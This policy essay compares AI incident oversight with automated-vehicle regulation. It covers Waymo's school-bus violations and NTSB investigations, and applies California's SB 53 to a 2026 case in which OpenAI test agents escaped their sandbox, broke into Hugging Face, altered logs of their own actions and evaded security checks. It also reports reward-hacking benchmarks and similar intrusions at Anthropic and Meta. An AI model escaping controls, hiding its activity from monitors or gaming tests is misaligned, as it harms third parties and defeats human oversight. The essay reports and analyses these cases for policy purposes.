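The tracker makes selective publication harder because every model faces the same scenarios, but the rankings depend heavily on the test. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on the reward hacking test, while Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google and OpenAI could each appear to be the safer developer by quoting a true figure from the same website.

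Gray Swan has some ties to the companies it grades. It sells private evaluations to developers and is working with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, on 12 more benchmarks, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### Why 62.8% is not a rate of harm

Gray Swan's tracker is closer to a crash test than to a crash rate like Waymo's. Waymo counts people who were hurt and divides by miles driven. Gray Swan stages situations in which an agent may cheat and reports results per attempt, because there is no agreed equivalent of miles for AI.

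How often an agent misbehaves in use also depends on how often it has the opportunity. Suppose one model cheats at half of its opportunities but gets one in every 10,000 tasks, while another cheats at 4% of its opportunities but gets one in every 100 tasks. The second would cheat eight times as often in practice. The benchmark weights its 25 scenarios equally, whereas Waymo adjusts its comparison for where its cars drive. Each scenario is worth four percentage points, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the rest would score 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

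Small changes in the set-up can also greatly change the rate of cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. An agent tested alone may therefore behave differently in a team.

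Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that he was testing its ability to play chess, and it used a chess program in all 20 runs. When he defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but the change is large enough to take seriously.

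Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that evaluators usually rely on human inspectors or AI judges to detect cheating, and that both can be unreliable. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, uses an AI monitor to spot cheating and treats its results as a lower bound.

Cheating also varies in how much harm it does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 41% of them negligible and 3% severe. The project has not verified the reports and has no count of the tasks that went smoothly, so its total, like Gray Swan's percentages, is not a rate of harm.

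The tracker is more useful for comparing models, or successive versions of one model, on a test their makers did not pick. These comparisons are useful only while the scenarios stay private and resemble the work people give to agents.

Waymo's case supports requiring every frontier developer to report results on the same safety measures when it releases a new model, with the counts behind each percentage. It also supports having someone other than the developers choose those measures before the results are known. For the rule to work, outsiders would need enough of the underlying records to recalculate the results, as IIHS did with Waymo's crash reports.

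## Waymo, school buses and the National Transportation Safety Board

Waymo's crash rates leave out dangerous driving that ends without a collision, such as passing a school bus while children are getting on or off. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report only crashes. In 2025, federal investigators learned from a news report, and then from cameras on a Texas school district's buses, that Waymo's cars were passing stopped buses.

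### Bus cameras in Austin

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove across the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only one known incident, from a media report. Staff thought others were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

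The Atlanta case led the Austin Independent School District to check footage from its own bus cameras, which record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. A contractor filters the clips, and district police then decide whether to mail a citation to the car's owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district's drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late October the cameras had recorded 12 violations by Waymo cars, and the district wrote to Waymo asking it to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, as NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported.

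Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its own monitoring had found the first known case, also on 22 September. Waymo may therefore have learned little about the fault from the cameras, but without them regulators would have had only one news story and the company's own account.

### A recall for a fix already installed

Waymo traced the fault to software it had deployed widely in mid-September, which changed how its cars predicted the behavior of other road users. The cars are programmed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

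Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November and assured the district that day that updates were in place. On 20 November, the district's lawyers replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025) that they had now counted 19 violations, five of them after that assurance. In one, a Waymo passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during the morning and afternoon school runs until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo declined because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

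Those five violations show that Waymo's assurance was premature, and the district could prove this without asking Waymo for anything. They don't prove that the correction failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

The letter soon reached NHTSA. On 24 November Tanya Topka, head of its defects office, cited the 19 violations in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the new software, so the recall changed nothing on the road, but it put the cause and the dates on the public record. The timing suggests that the district's evidence helped prompt the recall, though Waymo might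 have filed it anyway.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while the district counted 19 violations. Both counts can be right, since Waymo left out violations that had another cause or brought no citation. But fixing the fault would not necessarily stop violations with other causes.

Human drivers also pass stopped buses. Austin's schools recorded thousands of violations in the same school year, and School Bus Fleet reported that human drivers committed the vast majority. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He may be right, but checking his claim requires knowing how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped bus. NHTSA asked for that number for each car in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025),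 sent to Waymo on 3 December.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

Violations continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo approached a stopped school bus in Austin from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

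The NTSB published these details seven weeks later in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). They point to a different cause from the one in the recall, because the car waited and sent a question to a person in Michigan, who gave the wrong answer. The bus's cameras could show the car stopping and moving off, but only Waymo had the exchange with Michigan, so the investigators needed evidence from both.

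The board later added a 25 March violation to its investigation, as Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported.

### NHTSA's second look

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. They make up about three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*, 2026). The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported finishing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

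Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software fix, which is worrying but weaker evidence than it seems. Almost a year had passed since the fix, compared with about two months between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair. Most incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if they had become less frequent. Outsiders cannot work out the rate because NHTSA withheld the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

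Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer at the scene. Waymo cars may pass stopped buses unnoticed in cities without stop-arm cameras.

### An investigator that cannot give orders

NHTSA is trying to determine whether Waymo's cars have a defect that the company must fix. The NTSB, which opened its investigation in January 2026, tries to establish why incidents happened, regardless of who was responsible. The NTSB has no enforcement powers (Education Week, 2026). It can compel companies to hand over records, but it can't order a recall or fine a company for a dangerous design.

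A typical investigation works like this:

1. The board chooses a case. It handles about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 accidents on roads, railways, water and pipelines, with about 400 employees, so it can take on very few road crashes.
2. It names organisations with useful expertise as parties to the investigation. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the board has complete discretion over whom to include, except that the Federal Aviation Administration must be a party in aviation cases.
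3. The parties sign a form and help establish the facts under the direction of the board's staff. NTSB forbids them to withhold anything relevant and can remove a party whose conduct harms the investigation.
4. The board publishes a preliminary report, often within about a month, and a final one after 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Philip Koopman is an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles.
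5. Its five members vote on the probable cause and on safety recommendations. As NTSB (2024) explains, the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.

Waymo's engineers know its software better than anyone at the board, which is a reason to let the company help investigate itself despite the apparent conflict of interest. The board's members still decide the cause themselves. The Austin school district is also a party to the investigation, so Waymo is not the only one supplying facts.

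Nobody has to adopt the board's recommendations. After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the board issued recommendations covering Tesla's driver assistance. In April 2018 its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, was still publicly encouraging Tesla to act on them, according to Auto Connected Car News' *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (2018).

### The Uber death in Tempe

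On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an Uber employee behind the wheel. The employee had been looking at her phone, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause.

The board also published details of the car's design that Uber had not. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the European Transport Safety Council's summary, *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*. At 39 mph, the speed at impact, a car covers about 320 feet in that time. But WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian In Fatal Crash* reported from the board's documents that the system did not recognise her as a pedestrian crossing outside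 a crosswalk, and that Uber had not designed its braking to avoid an imminent collision.

The NTSB found that Uber's management contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising test drivers badly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when a machine drives well. It also blamed Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight. If a regulator had been the only investigator, it would have had little reason to publish the finding about the department, because it would have been judging its own work or that of a fellow authority.

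The National Transportation Safety Board argued in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in a letter to NHTSA that companies testing automated vehicles on public roads should have to meet risk management requirements. More than six years later, NHTSA was still researching ways to measure how such vehicles drive.

### Tesla's removal from the Mountain View investigation

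Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. Tesla became a party to the investigation but kept making its own statements. It said that the driver had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for the last six seconds.

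The board removed Tesla as a party to the investigation in April for releasing information before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had withdrawn because "an agreement that prevents public release of information for over a year is unacceptable", according to Fortune's *Tesla Autopilot crash investigation timeline* (2018). Tesla also accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety. The board still expected Tesla to answer requests for data, and Tesla stayed a party to two other investigations.

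The board's preliminary report that June included details Tesla had left out. The warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, and it had sped up from 62 to about 71 mph in the final three seconds without braking. In its final report, in 2020, the board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention was ineffective. It also found that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, which supported Tesla's account.

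Tesla had a point about delay, since almost two years passed between the crash and the final report while other Tesla owners kept using Autopilot. Sumwalt answered that the party agreement does not stop a company from acting quickly against a threat to public safety, but that addresses repairs, not the public's wait for information. The preliminary report is a better answer, because it gave readers checked facts within three months. Tesla's statements came out sooner, but Tesla chose which facts to include.

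### Whether one company's crash teaches the others

The Cruise crash in 2023 showed that a robotaxi could do more damage after a collision by trying to pull over. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, a Summer 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the industry did not learn from it. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a turning Waymo struck a metal barrier, which caught on the car. The car began pulling over with the barrier attached instead of stopping, and scraped five parked vehicles.

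The essay uses NHTSA's incident database to argue that robotaxis have kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets in the two years since the Cruise crash. It gives no count of these cases or method for choosing them, so it does not show how common the behaviour is or whether it is increasing. It may also be right for a car to clear the road after a minor bump. The argument is best treated as a reason to do a proper count. Outsiders could try this with Waymo's published crash narratives, but not with Tesla's, which are redacted.

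The essay's legal argument is stronger. NHTSA can make a company recall vehicles that share a defect, but another company's cars, even if they make the same mistake, run different software. Cruise's recall therefore did not require Waymo to check what its cars did after a collision, and Waymo's school-bus recall did not require Zoox or Tesla to test theirs around buses.

Aviation has ways to spread such lessons. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 because its speed sensors iced up and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed, Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, and pilots around the world had to train for stalls at high altitude. Pilots can also report near misses confidentially through a system run by NASA. The essay argues that NHTSA should be able to describe an unsafe behaviour and order every operator to show, by a deadline, that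 its vehicles do not share it.

Other companies can learn from an investigation only if it explains how the failure happened. Zoox can do little with the fact that a Waymo passed a school bus, but if it learns that a remote assistant wrongly told the car the bus's signals were off, it can check its own remote staff for the same mistake. Companies may resist publishing that much detail about themselves, so an outside investigator must be able to publish it.

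### What made the investigators independent

The school district, NHTSA and the NTSB were all independent of Waymo, but in different ways:

| | Austin school district | NHTSA | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Waymo's records | Only what Waymo chose to send | Legally binding information requests | Subpoenas, plus Waymo's duties as a party |
| Choice of what to examine | Violations around its own buses | Vehicle defects and federal standards | Any cause, including failures by regulators |
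| Expertise | Police who know traffic law | Vehicle engineers | Crash investigators, helped by the parties' engineers |
| Right to publish | Released its videos | Publishes, but withholds material it accepts as confidential | Publishes its findings without needing Waymo's consent |

Legal access matters most when a company stops cooperating. After Tesla lost its place in the Mountain View investigation, the board still got enough data to correct Tesla's account. The law firm Cruise hired saw the company's internal messages only because Cruise wanted the review.

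An investigator also needs to decide for itself what to investigate. If Uber had set the terms in Tempe, it could have limited the investigation to what its employee was doing with her phone. The board was free to look further, so it also examined the roles of Uber's management and the state of Arizona.

Expertise is harder to secure by law. The school district could prove that Waymo's cars were passing its buses, but not why. NHTSA has engineers who can investigate the cause, but it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, according to the Issues in Science and Technology essay. The National Transportation Safety Board makes up for its small size by borrowing experts from the companies it investigates. This works only because the board can check what those experts say and remove them.

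The NTSB differs most clearly from NHTSA in its right to publish. Federal law allows the board to disclose even trade secrets when necessary to protect health and safety, usually after giving the company a chance to comment. The public does not know exactly how many times Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses, although NHTSA may.

These cases support having a permanent investigator, separate from both the developer and its regulator, examine serious AI incidents. It would need the legal power to get the developer's records, the freedom to set its own scope, staff who understand the models, and the right to publish without the developer's consent. Such a rule depends on outsiders having their own evidence, as Austin's schools did, and on the investigator being able to act on it before the developer reports anything.

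## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and California's reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, much as Austin's schools had their own evidence about Waymo's cars. OpenAI then announced its part in the incident, although no law clearly required it to. On 10 August a California official told state legislators that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

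### Eight weeks from the first sighting to the announcement

The order of events comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from press coverage of the company's longer technical report:

- Late May: An internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- 27 June: A security tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
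- 5 July: OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage the day before. It removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service that had failed.
- 7 July: Testing resumed, as CyberScoop reported.
- 11 July: The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.
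- 19 July: Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, as Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
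- 26 August: OpenAI published its full technical report, which runs to 37 pages.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident a day after it made the connection, while Cruise took a month to correct its crash report. The August report also included facts that embarrassed the company, such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Forlini noted that it left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, which outsiders would need to judge how far the test itself encouraged the behaviour.

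OpenAI took much longer to notice the problem than to announce it. It concedes that the leaders of its July response had not grasped what the agents were doing, though others had seen agents on the internet in late May. Similarly, a paralegal at Cruise wrote the company's crash report without knowing what its engineers had learned overnight.

OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not do so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. Its new rules, which are easier to judge, require staff to pause the activity for the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

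### What SB 53 counts as an incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which defines a critical safety incident as any of four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the internal numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
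3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

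- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or commit an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

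The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer loses control of an agent, which gets into a hospital's network and could shut down equipment at any moment. Until someone dies or is injured, the law does not count this as a loss of control. The rule would require a report only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that met the rest of the deception clause.

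### Applying the four definitions

| Kind of incident | Facts of the Hugging Face case | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | No death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human direction, but limited financial harm and no injuries | No |
| Loss of control | The agents escaped OpenAI's controls, but no death or injury followed | No |
| Deception | The agents concealed some of their activity, and the effect on catastrophic risk is open to argument | Arguable |

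The agents' conduct fit SB 53's description of a catastrophe fairly well, since they attacked another company unsupervised and evaded their developer, but the harm was far too small to meet the law's threshold.

Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depends on the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, break it into three conditions and conclude that the incident might meet each but does not clearly meet all of them:

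- Deception against the developer. The agents might have been hiding from OpenAI, or they might simply have used every available means to finish their task. In July the public did not know whether they had tried to conceal anything.
- An evaluation not designed to elicit the behaviour. The commentary thinks the incident arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
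- Materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was physically hurt and the financial harm was limited.

The statute excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, but news reports have sometimes read this exception too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If every safety test were exempt, a developer could avoid the clause by keeping its most dangerous models in testing permanently.

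Evidence published since July strengthens the case for deception. Outside researchers brought in by OpenAI found that the agents had altered records of their own actions. They also found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI could answer that the agents altered the records to fool the program that scored their test, and that this program is not part of its "controls or monitoring", but that answer works less well for the security checks.

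Arnold and Llerena seem to put too much weight on the small amount of harm when they assess catastrophic risk. The deception clause is the only one of the four that can apply before any harm occurs, so the absence of injuries doesn't show whether it applies. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of its models. However, almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential for harm, so the clause must require more than that to be meaningful. The state's conclusion is sound on the first three definitions but debatable on deception.

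### What the state actually decided

The state's position comes from one exchange at a legislative hearing, recorded in CalMatters' automatic transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, whether any reports had come in through the SB 53 portal. Snow gave no number, but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on information sharing and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

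He did not say which threshold. Bauer-Kahan then listed several thresholds that a company would have to meet, including the law's minimum for computing power, the 50 casualties and the $1 billion. The office's later statement to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, suggests he meant the definition of an incident. A spokesperson said the law does not aim to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies.

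Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its full report. At the same hearing, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said he could not yet give a "categorical legal or policy classification" because the investigation was still under way. The state may have had confidential information that supported its view, but it has published no reasoning on the deception clause. The conclusion also suits the state, which would otherwise have to explain why it had no report from OpenAI.

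### The defence of a narrow rule

A narrow rule has advantages. AI agents routinely cut corners on their tasks, and Forlini quotes OpenAI describing the fight against such cheating as "a constant effort". If developers had to report every case, officials could receive thousands of reports and miss the few that mattered. NHTSA cut back reports of minor crashes in 2025.

This defence works against a rule covering every misbehaving agent, but it is much weaker against one covering agents that break into other organisations' systems, because developers have disclosed only a handful of such cases. Reporting them would also take little work, since California's form requires only four items. Arnold and Llerena argue that a light reporting duty should cover many kinds of incident, while the narrow categories in today's laws should trigger more demanding disclosures.

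They also point out that the deception clause is circular. A developer often cannot tell whether an agent deceived it, or whether the event shows a greater risk to the public, until someone has investigated. The clause makes reporting depend on those answers, though reports are meant to help officials find them. NHTSA avoids this problem by requiring a report whenever driver assistance was on near the time of a crash, whether or not it caused the crash.

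Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policies to build on. By that standard the law failed its first serious test, because it did not clearly require a report to the state on the most informative incident of the year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. He later told Mission Local, while running for Congress, that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. That claim can't be tested because SB 1047 never took effect.

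A spokesperson for Newsom responded to such criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true of the reporting rule. The law requires a yearly review of the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but that requirement does not mention the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services can decide that a federal reporting rule is an adequate substitute for California's, but the reporting provisions give it no power to expand the list of incidents. Snow said his office was reviewing the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change.

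Officials have one other way to learn about trouble inside a developer. Large frontier developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Cal OES's portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists these summaries next to incident reports. A summary might have mentioned the agents, but the developer decides what to assess and can propose a different schedule. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments rewards companies that assess less if there is no minimum standard for the assessments.

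### When the clock starts

SB 53 starts its 15 days when a developer "discovers" an incident, and the definitions do not explain that word. Suppose the legislature had removed the requirement of harm, so that OpenAI's incident was plainly reportable. The deadline would still depend on which event counted as the discovery:

| Event that starts the clock | Deadline after 5 days | Deadline after 15 days |
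|---|---|---|
| 27 June: first security alert | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: security incident opened | 10 July | 20 July |
| 16 July: Hugging Face's announcement | 21 July | 31 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI traces the attack to its own models | 25 July | 4 August |

OpenAI would naturally start the clock on 20 July, which gives it until 4 August to report. It had already told the public by then, so the rule would only have required it to file a form. If the clock had started at the first alert and run for five days, as NHTSA's does for serious crashes, a report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

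The event that starts the reporting period matters more than the period's length. A 15-day deadline counted from the first alert falls on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, while a five-day deadline counted from OpenAI's discovery falls well after the attack.

Under NHTSA's rule, a carmaker's reporting clock starts when it has notice of a crash, even if the claim is unverified. On 27 June OpenAI had notice of agents misbehaving on its own network, which is closer to a car swerving on a test track than to a crash. A literal copy of the rule would have started OpenAI's clock only when it had notice that its agents had harmed someone else.

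Even then, Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July would probably not have counted. A news story about a crash usually identifies the make of car, but Hugging Face reported an attack by an AI agent whose developer nobody had publicly identified. OpenAI read the news and asked whether it was a victim. The victim of an AI incident may therefore be unable to give the developer notice, so the developer has to rely on its own alerts.

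The law would produce the 2 July deadline only if it defined the reportable event as an agent getting past the limits its developer set, even if the agent had not yet affected anyone outside the company. Staff would then have to report alerts that later turned out to be harmless, and some would respond by setting their tools to raise fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first, with a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the problem. The notice for 27 June could have been two sentences long.

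It's uncertain whether such a notice would have protected Hugging Face. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to review reports and pass them to other authorities, but its reporting provisions don't let the office stop a test and don't require anyone to warn the victim. The notice would more likely have helped inside the company. If an alert had started a legal deadline, continuing the test on 27 June would have required a written reason and probably the attention of someone more senior than the on-call staff.

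### Anthropic, Meta and a website in Germany

Kyla Guru, a cyber policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had searched about 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI's announcement. It found three cases in which its models had broken into the live systems of real organisations, whose names were very similar to those used in the test. A vendor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Guru said that Anthropic stopped the testing, notified the organisations and asked an outside group to review the cases.

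Anthropic's cases fall even further outside SB 53 than OpenAI's. They injured nobody, and by Anthropic's account the models believed they were still in an exercise, so there was little sign of deception. One case involved a model that Anthropic does not class as frontier, and the law only encourages reports for such models. Yet an intrusion affects an organisation in much the same way whether or not the model meant to deceive its developer.

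The way Anthropic found these cases is a good argument for public reports. Guru said the publicity about OpenAI had led Anthropic to search its logs. A confidential report to California officials would have given it no reason to do so, and the three organisations might never have learned what had happened.

In July, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not mean they had had no incidents. Within weeks, Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported. Snow told the hearing that the public knew about the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases because of "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation".

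Voluntary disclosure has limits even at a company that has been candid. After OpenAI published its August report, Reuters linked the company to an earlier incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local described that incident as previously undisclosed and not covered by SB 53. The August report was about Hugging Face, so leaving out the German incident did not make it false, but readers could easily have taken its long account of May, June and July as complete.

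By then OpenAI had changed its position on regulation. On 22 August it called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the company had opposed the law. OpenAI made the call four days before the full report, when a willingness to accept regulation was useful to it.

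The company also has a less cynical reason. Under a voluntary system, a developer that publishes its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that hides them, as Arnold and Llerena observe. OpenAI has already faced that scrutiny and would benefit if its competitors had to publish their failures too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a stronger rule requiring developers to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web. Such records would resolve the question about instructions that OpenAI's report left open, but an unedited record of a break-in could help an attacker.

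### New York, Illinois, the EU and Washington

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's SB 53, according to Arnold and Llerena. The three laws therefore have the same gap, and fixing it in California would leave it open in the other two states.

The EU's rule covers a broader range of harm than California's but a narrower range of models. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and sets no minimum sum, so a break-in such as the one at Hugging Face might qualify. However, The Next Web notes that these duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol,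 which played a smaller part, is now public, so the duty might apply to its part in the incident if it was already on the market in July.

| Rule | Least harm that can trigger a report | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | One injury after lost control or stolen weights, or no harm in some cases of deception | Not reportable, according to the state |
| New York and Illinois | The same | Doubtful for the same reasons |
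| EU AI Act | Serious harm to people, property or certain other interests | Doubtful because OpenAI never released the main model |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order, for automated cars | Property damage likely to exceed $1,000, in some crashes | Does not apply to AI models |

California's property-damage threshold is a million times NHTSA's. NHTSA wants early warning of defects, while SB 53 is concerned with catastrophes, but a regulator that hears only about catastrophes gets no early warning of them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine industries and distinguished events that caused harm from near misses that could have. They found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. They suggest separate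 systems, which would fit AI fairly well, with compulsory reports for break-ins and a protected channel for near misses inside a developer's own network.

Federal rules do not fill the gap. The Trump administration's confidential framework for reviewing frontier models gives companies no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The White House showed companies the final version in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so the administration had time to learn of the problem. A White House official said only that the administration was still working with the industry to carry out the framework.

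The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would come closer. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill would cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours and define a critical safety incident by four triggers, three of which require no harm. If the 72 hours ran from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company made the incident public. The bill would matter more for a developer that made the same discovery and chose not to disclose it.

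## Who examined the OpenAI incident and on whose terms

OpenAI chose the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face break-in and set the period they could examine. Three researchers from two nonprofits accepted its invitation and published their report on 26 August, the same day as the company's own. Members of Congress, state attorneys general and the European Commission asked questions without an invitation, though their powers to get answers differed greatly.

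### Three researchers and six days on site

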